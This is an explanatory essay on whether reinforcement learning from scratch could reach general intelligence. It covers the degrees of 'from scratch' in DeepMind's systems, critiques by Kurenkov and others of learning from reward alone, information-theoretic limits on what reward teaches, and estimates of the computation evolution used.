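# Reaching General Intelligence by Learning from Scratch: Feasibility, Evolutionary Timescales and Research Decisions

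## What learning from scratch means, and the argument from evolution

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, learning from scratch means learning from reward and experience alone, without human demonstrations, other human data or built-in knowledge of the task. Most work on it belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible. The more ambitious supporters of learning from scratch hope it can reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a capable human.

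No machine has reached general intelligence by learning from scratch, but biological evolution seems to have done so. It had no teacher and no examples to copy, and over hundreds of millions of years it produced human beings. Some people take this as proof that the method works, while others conclude that because it took so long, repeating it on a computer could never be practical. Both conclusions are hard to judge without first settling what "from scratch" rules out, because hardly any system described that way starts with nothing.

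### Reinforcement learning in one small game

If a program is learning to play noughts and crosses, for example, the program is the *agent*, and the board and the opponent make up its *environment*. Placing a mark on a free square is an *action*, and one complete game is an *episode*. The agent isn't told which moves are good. As it acts, it receives a number called the *reward*, which here is 1 for winning the game and 0 for everything else.

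One simple way to learn is to keep a table with a number for every position, an estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all the rest at 0.5. The agent usually plays the move that leads to the highest number. Now and then it plays some other move at random, since otherwise it would never find out where the neglected moves lead. After a move it shifts the number of the earlier position a little towards the number of the later one:

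new V(earlier) = V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Here V is the estimate and α, the step size, is a small fraction. If α is 0.1, a position valued at 0.5 that leads straight to a win rises to 0.55 the first time and 0.595 the second. Over many later games, the positions before it rise too, and the effect of a win spreads back to the opening moves. Larger tasks have far too many positions for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead.

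The method works here partly because a beginner who plays at random wins some games by accident. Many tasks have sparse reward, which comes rarely and often only after a long sequence of correct actions, so a beginner acting at random may never receive any. The agent in this example is also helped by knowing in advance which position each of its moves will produce.

### Degrees of "from scratch"

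That kind of help is what separates one degree of "from scratch" from another. A ladder of four rungs covers most of what people mean by the phrase, with one system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) on each:

1. Human data plus RL. The system first imitates records of human behaviour and then improves by trial and error: AlphaGo. Language models that learn from human text before their RL training belong here too.
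2. No human data, but given rules: AlphaZero.
3. No given rules: MuZero.
4. No hand-designed learning algorithm: DiscoRL.

The lower three rungs follow DeepMind's account. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) charts a series of programs that drop human data, domain knowledge and known rules in turn, until MuZero needs none of them. The technical paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), explains that AlphaZero used the rules during its search to work out the position after a move, to know which moves were legal there, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero does all three with a learned model. A neural network turns the board or screen into an internal state and then predicts, for an imagined action, the next internal state, the reward, the long-run value and the likely best move.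 The internal state need not resemble a board. The 2020 claim that MuZero needs none of the earlier inputs is slightly generous, because the environment still supplies the list of legal moves in the actual position before the search begins. Designers also supply the score, the shape of the network and the search procedure.

In the same paper, the researchers counted even a game's maximum score as prior knowledge. The search needs values on a common scale, and the easy solution would have been to divide by that maximum. To avoid using prior knowledge, they scaled by the lowest and highest values found during the search instead.

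DiscoRL removes something different, the learning rule itself. The formula for noughts and crosses is a simple example of such a rule. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the learning rule with a neural network that started with random settings. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learned by whatever rule the network currently expressed. The researchers repeatedly estimated how well the agents did and adjusted the network to improve their performance. They then used the finished rule to train new agents in environments that had not been used in the search. People still wrote the search procedure and chose the environments.

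Such a rule may not transfer well to new settings. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports good performance in unfamiliar environments, but *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that learned algorithms often transfer poorly. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats it as an open question what happens when an agent using the DiscoRL rule has to cooperate with a teammate that is learning at the same time.

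### Kurenkov's case against starting from scratch

In 2018, Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student affiliated with the Stanford Vision Lab, argued that for most purposes there is little reason to learn from scratch. His essay in The Gradient, *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, is the clearest statement of the case against it. It criticizes what he calls "pure RL", in which the agent starts out knowing only which actions are possible and has to learn the skill entirely from interaction and reward. For brevity, he also applies the term to systems that have a model of their environment, so AlphaZero counts as pure RL even though it has the rules.

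He begins with an allegory in which a friend invites you to play a board game. You have never played a game of any kind, and the friend tells you which moves are valid but not what they mean or how the scoring works. You start playing without asking any questions, keep losing, and slowly notice patterns in your losses. After some weeks and many thousands of games, you narrowly win one. He says most RL methods learn this way, although no sensible person would.

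Kurenkov thinks pure RL's famous victories, above all AlphaGo Zero's in Go, are weak evidence that machines need not learn as people do. Go has nearly every property that makes a task easy. It is deterministic (each move has one certain result), discrete (positions and moves are distinct and countable), static (the board doesn't change while the player thinks) and fully observable (nothing is hidden). The rules are known, play divides into episodes, and games are easy to simulate and score. The only hard part is the number of moves available at each turn. He also lists Go as "single-agent", though it has two players, which makes sense only if the opponent counts as part of the environment. The team video game Dota 2 lacks several of these properties, and he grants that success there is more impressive. But Dota 2 is still easy to simulate, a software interface handles seeing and moving for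 the agent, and the training took thousands of years' worth of play.

He also sees "no clear benefit in starting from scratch" for most problems in AI, because people know what they want the agent to learn and can show it or explain it. Defenders of the approach usually argue that hand-coded human intuitions may restrict or mislead a system. He replies that prior knowledge can inform a learner without restricting it. For example, a Go program could begin with human games, or with experience of other board games, and would "likely" reach the same superhuman level. He adds that starting from scratch is a main reason why AI systems need so much data, are so opaque, do only one thing and break so easily.

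His argument depends heavily on that "likely", and he doesn't compare the two routes in Go. The allegory is also weaker than it looks, because the adult who would sensibly ask for the rules already has a lifetime of experience and a language to ask in. Kurenkov partly recognizes this, allowing that pure RL may make sense for very fundamental and general problems, such as those young babies deal with, because they are so broad that it is hard to do anything else. He gives this concession only one sentence, although general intelligence has much more in common with a baby's problem than with a board game. The concession is also hard to reconcile with his view that pure RL is most likely to fall short on open-ended tasks, such as driving or conversation.

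The best-known opposing view comes from Richard Sutton, a leading RL researcher. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the outside world is endlessly complex, and that designers should build in only general methods for discovering that complexity, not what people have already discovered. His view and Kurenkov's partly overlap, since Sutton objects to knowledge that designers write into a system, and Kurenkov agrees that rigid hand-written rules are unnecessary. The main question between them is whether a record of human behaviour counts as built in if a system learns from it by a general method.

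Kurenkov proposes remedies in a second essay, The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning*. An agent could receive a description of its goal as an input. It would then learn V(s, g), the value of state s when pursuing goal g, instead of V(s), which depends only on the state. It could also work from instructions or a few demonstrations. Or it could learn how to learn by practising on many earlier tasks, which researchers call meta-learning. DiscoRL found its rule by meta-learning, so it uses one of Kurenkov's remedies for starting from scratch, even though it is at the top of the ladder, furthest from human guidance.

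### Outer and inner loops

The puzzle goes away once we specify which learner starts from scratch. In DiscoRL, the slow search over learning rules starts from random settings. An agent that later uses the finished rule doesn't start from scratch, because it inherits the results of that search. The search is the outer loop, and each agent's own faster learning is the inner loop. In animals, natural selection is the outer loop, working on genes over many generations. The inner loop is each animal's learning within its lifetime, using a brain that selection has already shaped. A newborn baby therefore has a lot of built-in structure despite having almost no experience.

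The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains what each loop is good at. A business owner who learned only whether the business went bankrupt would have a single bit of information about millions or billions of decisions, and could not tell which ones were mistakes. But if many businesses try different things, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors. Selection among animals works the same way. In noughts and crosses, selection would keep each strategy fixed for many games, count its wins, and breed from the strategies that won most, ignoring what happened within each game, whereas the table method learns something from nearly every move.

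Learning methods can differ greatly in how much experience they need. The essay cites a comparison in which an ordinary RL method, which traces results back to the network's own settings, needed between a third and a tenth of the experience that an evolutionary method did, and even less on harder problems. Kurenkov, discussing the same line of research, remarks that evolutionary methods score about as well as pure RL on standard tests. Both can be right, because two methods can reach the same score after very different amounts of practice. A method called PILCO, which builds a model of its environment and plans with it, can learn to balance a pole on a cart within about 10 episodes, while common RL methods may struggle to do it in 10,000. However, PILCO needs too much computation to be used on problems much more complex than that one. Using less of either experience or computation may require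 more of the other.

The slow outer loop also has an advantage: its signal is the real outcome, while an inner loop usually learns from a substitute. DeepMind researchers trained 30 agents to play a capture-the-flag video game. Within matches, each agent learned from frequent points. A second process selected among the agents by matches won and adjusted how much each kind of point counted for each agent, so an agent that collected many points while its team lost would be eliminated. An outer loop can also produce a fast learner. For example, a network trained on a two-armed maze, where the reward switches sides from time to time, can end up with a rule like "after a few failures, try the other arm". The training is slow, but the network then adapts to each switch in a few tries.

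In the sense relevant here, evolution learned from scratch, whereas a human being starts with what evolution produced. A child's learning therefore doesn't show how few resources learning from scratch needs, because it is only the inner loop and depends on the outer loop of evolution that came before it.

### The timescale argument in both directions

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe an argument, made by several authors, that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to produce it too in the not-too-distant future. That conclusion covers any kind of engineering. Engineers could fulfil it by training a system on human text, which would not show whether learning from scratch works. An argument for learning from scratch therefore needs an extra premise about method. The hopeful version of that argument is set out in full below, with the evidence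 that bears on each premise.

1. Variation and selection, with no teacher, produced general intelligence on Earth. The evidence is biological, and neither side disputes it.
2. This was not a rare stroke of luck, so a similar process would have a fair chance of ending in a similar place. Observation of living things tests this, for instance whether clever animals evolved in several separate lineages.
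3. RL on a computer shares whatever features of evolution did the work. Theory about what reward alone can teach bears on this, and so do experiments with learning systems.
4. Somebody can pay for the search, perhaps because engineers can take shortcuts that evolution could not. Estimates of evolution's computation test this, along with experiments on how much experience learners need.
5. Therefore learning from scratch can produce general intelligence, and before long.

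The sceptical version starts from the same history.

6. The one process that has produced general intelligence without a teacher took hundreds of millions of years and, on a well-known estimate, about 10^41 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer). Estimates of brain activity and animal numbers test the figure.
7. A system that learns from scratch would have to repeat most of that work. A comparison of what evolution had to build with what a designer can skip tests this, and so do experiments.
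8. Nobody can pay for so much computation within any period that a research plan could cover. Trends in the price and supply of computing test this.
9. Therefore learning from scratch is not a feasible route to general intelligence.

Supporters of the hopeful version tend to overlook the role of luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that observers will always find that intelligent life evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was, because planets where it did not evolve have no observers. This selection effect means that our existence alone cannot establish that evolution was likely to produce intelligence.

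According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, researchers disagree about whether simulating the whole evolution of human intelligence is computationally feasible. Some hold that the computation needed is well within reach, while Shulman and Bostrom claim that matching it would take more than a century of Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A century at that rate is fifty doublings, or an increase by a factor of roughly 10^15.

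Even a gap of that size would not prove the sceptic right, because a learner might not have to repeat all of evolution's work to reach the same result. However, the selection effect that weakens the hopeful version of the argument also gives the sceptic some support. If Earth was lucky, its history understates how much work a fresh attempt should be expected to take.

### Whether it can work, and whether the next step is worth its cost

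Both versions of the argument reach a conclusion about feasibility, but people often read them as advice about whether to do the research. If learning from scratch were certain to succeed at 10^41 FLOP and impossible with less, it would be feasible in principle, but no one would have a reason to start. Even if a laboratory gave the whole programme a one-in-twenty chance of success, a small experiment might still be worth funding if its result would change what the laboratory did next, or if the method were useful for something short of general intelligence. Whether the next unit of research is worth its cost depends on what else the money could buy and how much researchers would learn from the result, and neither can be worked out from the history of life on Earth. An investor in Ineffable Intelligence, a company that bets on this kind of learning, has to consider both as well as the timescale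 argument.

Kurenkov mixes claims about feasibility with claims about efficiency. He suggests that more complex achievements may not be possible under pure RL, which is a claim about feasibility. He also complains of millions of wasted games and no clear benefit, but the wasted games show inefficiency and are poor evidence that the method must fail. His practical advice is milder than the title of his first essay. In *How to fix reinforcement learning*, he writes that work on pure RL "should not immediately stop", though he would value it only as a complement to other methods. He was about to begin a doctorate and said he would bet his own time on the alternatives.

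## What theory says about learning from reward alone

Theorists have asked whether reward alone could teach a learner everything that general intelligence includes, and how much experience that would take. The best-known argument that it could is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Most of the difficulty lies in the amount of experience needed, which the paper doesn't estimate.

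### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

Silver and colleagues argue that in a demanding world, pursuing even a simple reward takes many abilities. A squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember where they are and mislead rivals who might steal them. It therefore needs perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social skill, though none of these is its goal. They think the choice of reward hardly matters, because a squirrel that maximised survival time would need much the same abilities, and so would a kitchen robot that maximised cleanliness. They also think a single reward in a single, sufficiently rich environment would be enough for general intelligence.

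People can produce a particular behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding a program for every grammatical sentence. The hypothesis goes further and predicts that grammar would appear without being directly rewarded in an agent that had to talk to people in order to eat. However, it describes an agent that is already good at maximising reward and doesn't explain how to get one. The four researchers therefore add a conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become intelligent. They don't guarantee sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. They say the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some patterns over others). They also accept that people can construct environments in which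 learning fails.

The hypothesis also does not require learning from scratch. Silver and colleagues accept that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything, and that designers may give artificial agents similar built-in knowledge. Their main example of a rich environment is the human world, where an agent can watch other people, as a baby watches its mother. Evolution produced human intelligence without existing humans to learn from. An agent that became intelligent by growing up among humans would confirm the hypothesis without showing that reward would have been enough on its own.

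### Replies to the hypothesis

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair. If an environment demands an ability, whatever does best there must have it, which is close to true by definition. The conjecture about learning agents does have content, because it could be false. But Silver and colleagues don't say how much experience an agent should have before its failure counts as evidence against the conjecture.

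*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to the assumption that reward is a single number, or scalar. Silver and colleagues argue that one number can represent a weighted combination of several goals, and they treat methods that keep the goals separate as solutions to special cases. Adding goals together loses information. If an animal gains 3 points for food and loses 3 for an injury, its total is 0, the same as if nothing had happened. But an agent in their framework also receives observations at every step, so it may be able to see the wound. A single number therefore restricts the agent's goals more than it restricts what the agent can learn about its situation.

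In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander reads the hypothesis as a generalisation from a list of abilities, including perception, language and imitation, and proposes testing it on another ability, designing RL agents. Humans can do this, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. If no reward could lead an RL agent to do it, reward would not be enough for at least one human ability. And if humans can't design good enough RL agents, this route to general intelligence is of no practical use to us, even if it would work in principle. DiscoRL, whose learning rule came from an automated search, is a step towards passing this test, but it doesn't pass, because people wrote the search. Alexander means an agent that writes the code for another agent much as it might write a poem.

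To explain RL, Alexander imagines an agent that answers arithmetic questions in English but starts out knowing neither English nor arithmetic. It replies with gibberish and loses a point each time. It takes millions of turns to give a correct answer by luck, and billions more to work out what the questions are about. He made these numbers up, but in simple cases we can calculate the expected wait for a first success.

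### The cost of blind exploration

Imagine a task that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent has b possible actions, and only one exact sequence of k actions earns a reward. An agent that acts at random chooses correctly with probability 1/b at each step, so it gets the whole sequence right with probability (1/b)^k. On average, the number of episodes up to and including the first success is therefore

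expected episodes = b^k

With 4 actions and 20 steps, an agent acting at random needs an average of 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, episodes to find the one rewarded sequence. A simulator running a million episodes per second would take almost 13 days. For a 40-step sequence, it would take about 38 billion years. Every episode before the first success returns zero reward, so the agent has nothing to reinforce. Trying every sequence once, in order, would only halve the average wait.

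If the agent instead finds out after each action whether that action was right, it needs at most b tries to find the correct first action, at most b more to find the second, and so on. The total is at most b × k episodes, which grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

| Steps in the sequence (k), with 4 actions per step | Episodes with reward only at the end (average) | Episodes with feedback at every step (at most) |
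|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 80 |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 160 |

Starting episodes near the goal has a similar effect. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) studied a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the cliff and back to the start, with a reward only at the far end. They took a recording of one successful walk and started the agent just before the end, where a single correct action earned the reward. Once it had learned that action, they moved the starting point back. In the 20-step lock, this method would again take at most 80 episodes, four for each starting point. Later episodes are longer, so the number of actions grows with the square of the lock's length, to at most 840 here. In the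 cliff walk, Salimans and Chen found that the number of steps needed to learn grew exponentially with the length of the walk when episodes began at the usual start, and quadratically with their method. They then applied the method to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

Both shortcuts rely on outside help. Step-by-step feedback requires something that can recognise a correct action. Salimans and Chen needed a demonstration and a simulator that could restart partway through it.

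The lock is also an unusually harsh task, because most tasks can be done in more than one way. If W sequences earn the reward, the average wait falls to b^k / W. With a billion winning sequences, the 20-step task would take about 1,100 episodes instead of a trillion. The wait depends on the share of random attempts that succeed, so a long task can be easy to start learning if that share is large.

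### How much information a reward carries

Information theory gives a more general way to count the cost. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, then learning whether it succeeded gives it, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, because failure was almost certain anyway. In the 20-step lock, a random attempt carries about 4 × 10^−11 bits. The correct sequence is 20 choices among four actions, which takes 40 bits to specify. Dividing 40 by that tiny amount gives about 10^12 episodes, in agreement with the earlier calculation.

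A success-or-failure signal supplies much less than 1 bit when the outcome is predictable, so rounding its value up to 1 bit, as people often do, can mislead. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs that compared ways of memorising a random number between 1 and N. It predicts that a learner that sees the number needs a fixed number of episodes, while one that is told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes proportional to N, and it reports that the results matched this prediction. The post counts "right or wrong" as 1 bit. But if every guess supplied a whole bit, about 20 guesses would be enough to find a number up to a million, as they are when the answer is "too high" or "too low". With "right or wrong", it takes hundreds of thousands of guesses because nearly all the answers are predictable.

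Recent discussion of the argument has centred on language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict human text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and sees the correct token after each prediction. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, compared this with RL in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL on hard reasoning problems, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before learning whether its answer was correct, so it learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. He concludes that for tasks that need a million tokens, RL provides around a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

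Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives the limit on how much policy gradient methods, the kind of RL most often used on language models, can learn from each episode. After an episode, these methods make all the agent's actions in it more or less likely, depending on the difference between the actual and expected reward. The actions came from the agent's own policy, so only this difference carries new information about the task. If it can take B values, an episode teaches at most log₂ B bits, regardless of its length or the network's size, and an agent that never receives a reward learns nothing.

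If RL delivers so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training a small add-on to a language model instead of the whole model. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers and did as well as retraining the whole model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted only 13 numbers. RL raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. Another table in the paper lists the untrained score as 88%, a figure taken from earlier work, which would make the improvement much smaller. In either case, 13 numbers can't contain school mathematics, so the model must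 have learned most of it in pretraining. Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems there.

### Why a few bits can be enough after pretraining

RL on language models works well despite these limits, often improving a model within tens or hundreds of training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative reply to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, attributes this to the relevance of the information RL provides. RL provides very little information, but all of it concerns success at the task, while most of the far larger amount from pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task. As evidence, the essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers provides far more bits than RL on the same answers, yet usually works less well.

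Ord had similarly acknowledged that some bits are worth more than others and that his figures are upper limits. He suspects that the shortage of information will result in a lack of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents were superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, great skill at a chosen task is weak evidence that the same method will produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues would expect breadth to come from an environment that requires it, and separate Atari games don't require it.

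Another essay by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that RL training needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling is thin. Getting few bits of information from reward also wouldn't be enough to produce such poor returns. If RL always learned a thousand times less from the same computation, every improvement would take a thousand times more computation, but returns wouldn't diminish any faster.

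These arguments do not support learning from scratch. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees with Patel that pretraining must first get a model to succeed reasonably often. RL can then make the small, precise change that remains. An agent starting from scratch has to learn everything from experience, including perception and language. According to the essay, this is why older RL systems needed so much practice and gained little from larger networks, since they received too little information to use the extra capacity.

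### Learning from more than the final reward

Thinking Machines Lab says that the 1-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods, and that an agent that learns to predict its observations could extract much more from each episode. The blind cliff walk is a simple example. The reward arrives only at the end, but the agent can learn that one action sends it back to the start while the other takes it somewhere new. If it records this and seeks out unfamiliar positions, it needs at most two tries at each one, so the number of tries no longer grows exponentially, even without a demonstration. This record of what each action does is a simple world model. In richer environments, though, most observations have nothing to do with the task, so a world model, like pretraining, provides many bits but few about success.

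An agent with a value function, like the table for noughts and crosses, can treat reaching a situation close to a known reward as an intermediate success. Before the first reward, however, all the values are equal and give no guidance. The values can also become inaccurate over long tasks, because each estimate is learned from a later estimate and inherits its errors. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* reports tests of this on simulated robot and puzzle tasks that took more than 1,000 steps. The agents learned from up to a billion examples that covered what they needed, so exploration wasn't the obstacle. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks. Shortening the chain of estimates was the only remedy that worked throughout, and most current ways of doing so are likely to ease the problem without removing it, according to the essay.

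Self-play keeps the reward informative. In a game without draws, two equally strong players each win half the time, so each result provides close to 1 bit of information, the most a win or loss can provide. This stays true as the learner improves, because its opponent improves too. Self-play also avoids the long wait for a first success, because one side wins each game even when both play at random. But it works only if the task can be turned into a contest, and a learner that beats a copy of itself may not be good at anything else.

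A curriculum, a series of tasks that become harder as the learner improves, can also keep the success rate near one half, but a person usually has to order the tasks by difficulty. A stronger model could provide more information by grading each token, but learning from scratch rules out using such a teacher.

### What worst-case theory leaves open

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no general learning method can work. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, which concerns search, in 1997. Suppose each of a finite set of options has a hidden score from a finite set of possible scores. A search method tests the options one at a time without repeating any, and it may use earlier scores to choose what to test next. If every possible assignment of scores to options is equally likely, all such methods perform equally well on average after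 any given number of tests.

For example, if each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. The first box contains a prize in four of them, and the second box does too in two of those four. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, opening the first box doesn't help us predict what is in the second, so no rule for choosing the next box can help. Wolpert had earlier proved, similarly, that no method of learning from examples does better than another on cases it hasn't seen, when averaged over all possible patterns.

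The theorems are about these averages, and almost all the arrangements in them have no pattern. They don't show that all methods do equally well in any particular world, or in a collection of worlds that share some regularity. The equality does hold for smaller collections in which shuffling the scores among the options always produces another member. All possible combination locks of a given size form such a collection. If the agent learns only whether a complete sequence opened the lock, every method that never repeats a sequence needs about half of b^k attempts on average. If the agent also learns something about partial success, the equality no longer holds, because a method that uses this information will beat one that ignores it.

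The real world has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Fruit grows near other fruit, objects keep their shape when they move, and a slightly better eye usually helps an animal even when it is still imperfect. Evolution depended on regularities like these, since a small change to a genome often changes an animal's chances only slightly. The exponential figures apply to tasks with no structure to exploit, so they can't show that learning from scratch is infeasible in the real world. Whether it is feasible remains open, because a learner benefits from structure only if its inductive biases suit that structure, and theory doesn't tell us how much information those biases would have to contain or how much computation it would take to find them.

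## Estimates of the computation evolution used

Theory doesn't settle how much computation learning from scratch would take, so several people have turned to evolution, the one known success, and estimated how much computation animal brains performed on the way to human beings. The figure they argue about most, 10^41 FLOP, comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report. Ajeya Cotra wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She wanted to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast allowed for any kind of training, not just learning from scratch. She estimated how much computation the training would take by comparing it with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

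### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is all the computation in animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra multiplied two factors:

total computation = seconds since the first neurons × FLOP per second in all brains alive at one time

The first factor is fairly certain. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

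The second factor is mostly about worms. An estimate of wild animal numbers puts the nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, at between 10^20 and 10^22 individuals, and Cotra took 10^21. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). She allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP per second, or roughly one operation per synapse per second, which gives 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second for all of them. The 7 billion people then alive, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, came to almost as much. But people are very recent, while tiny animals have probably been about as common throughout, so she treated the worm as the average ancestor. The total is

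10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The worm population alone could be ten times larger or smaller, and nobody has measured how many operations a synapse is equivalent to. The sum also leaves out insects, fish and everything else. Cotra wrote that she hadn't investigated these numbers very thoroughly and had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She said the true figure might be higher because cells that came before true neurons may have done some of the computation, and because simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She left these omissions uncorrected to offset the wastefulness of natural selection, which suggests a lower figure, and called the result a fudge.

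Cotra considered six hypotheses about the smallest amount of computation that could train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She gave 80% to the five that required less computation than the evolution anchor, 10% to the evolution anchor, and 10% to the possibility that all six were too low. She therefore thought it about 90% likely that roughly 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, though the anchor's 10% weight is easily misread as that probability. The hypothesis she considered most likely, at 30%, had a median of only 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

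One of her reasons was that machines had already matched some evolved skills with very little computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. On her figures, evolution used more than that every second, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures that had the first neurons. The comparison is less helpful for learning from scratch, because AlphaStar began by imitating human games.

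### The lifetime anchor

The smallest of Cotra's anchors covers a single human life. She assumed that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The brain figure comes from Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post reviewing the debate, summarises his reasoning. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP. Carlsmith's own range was 10^13 to 10^17, so the anchor could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

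Cotra didn't believe that 10^24 FLOP would be enough, so she raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP. AI systems already needed much more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, objects and simple physics that a machine would have to acquire. A comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts suggested that the artificial versions usually cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. She called her choice of a thousand somewhat arbitrary. She then ruled out, or gave less probability to, amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since nobody had built transformative AI with them. This moved the median to about 10^28 FLOP. She gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%.

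The two anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because they cover different processes. The lifetime anchor covers only the inner loop, in which one person learns. The evolution anchor includes the outer loop that produced the brain, but it assumes that human designers would search hardly any better than natural selection did.

### Counting neurons instead

Shulman and Bostrom had worked out the cost of rerunning evolution eight years earlier, by a different route. They began with 10^19 insects and gave each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals brought the total to 10^25 neurons. They then considered how many operations it would take to simulate one neuron for one second:

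- A very simple model needs about 1,000.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million.
- A model that divides the neuron into many compartments needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more again.
- A model that treats groups of neurons together needs 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple one.

They concluded that a computer would need a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to get through a billion years of evolution in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total would be between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end looks like a mistake. Their lowest assumption is 1 operation per neuron per second, so simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times normal speed would need 10^34 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total. Even this lowest total is slightly more than Cotra's estimate.

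Nearly all of this range comes from the amount of computation assigned to each neuron. Better counts of insects or worms would barely narrow it, because the uncertainty is how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for intelligence. Cotra chose a value near the low end, since her 10,000 FLOP per second for a worm with 302 neurons is about 33 FLOP per second per neuron.

### The cost of a world to live in

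These estimates cover only brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objects that neurons fire in response to what an animal encounters, so a simulation of the neurons would also have to simulate the animal's surroundings. Even AlphaGo's training needed a simulated board. He thinks the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second to run. A planet with a realistic atmosphere is at the other extreme, and he mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer, running at 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, that was built to simulate the atmosphere alone. He couldn't say how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

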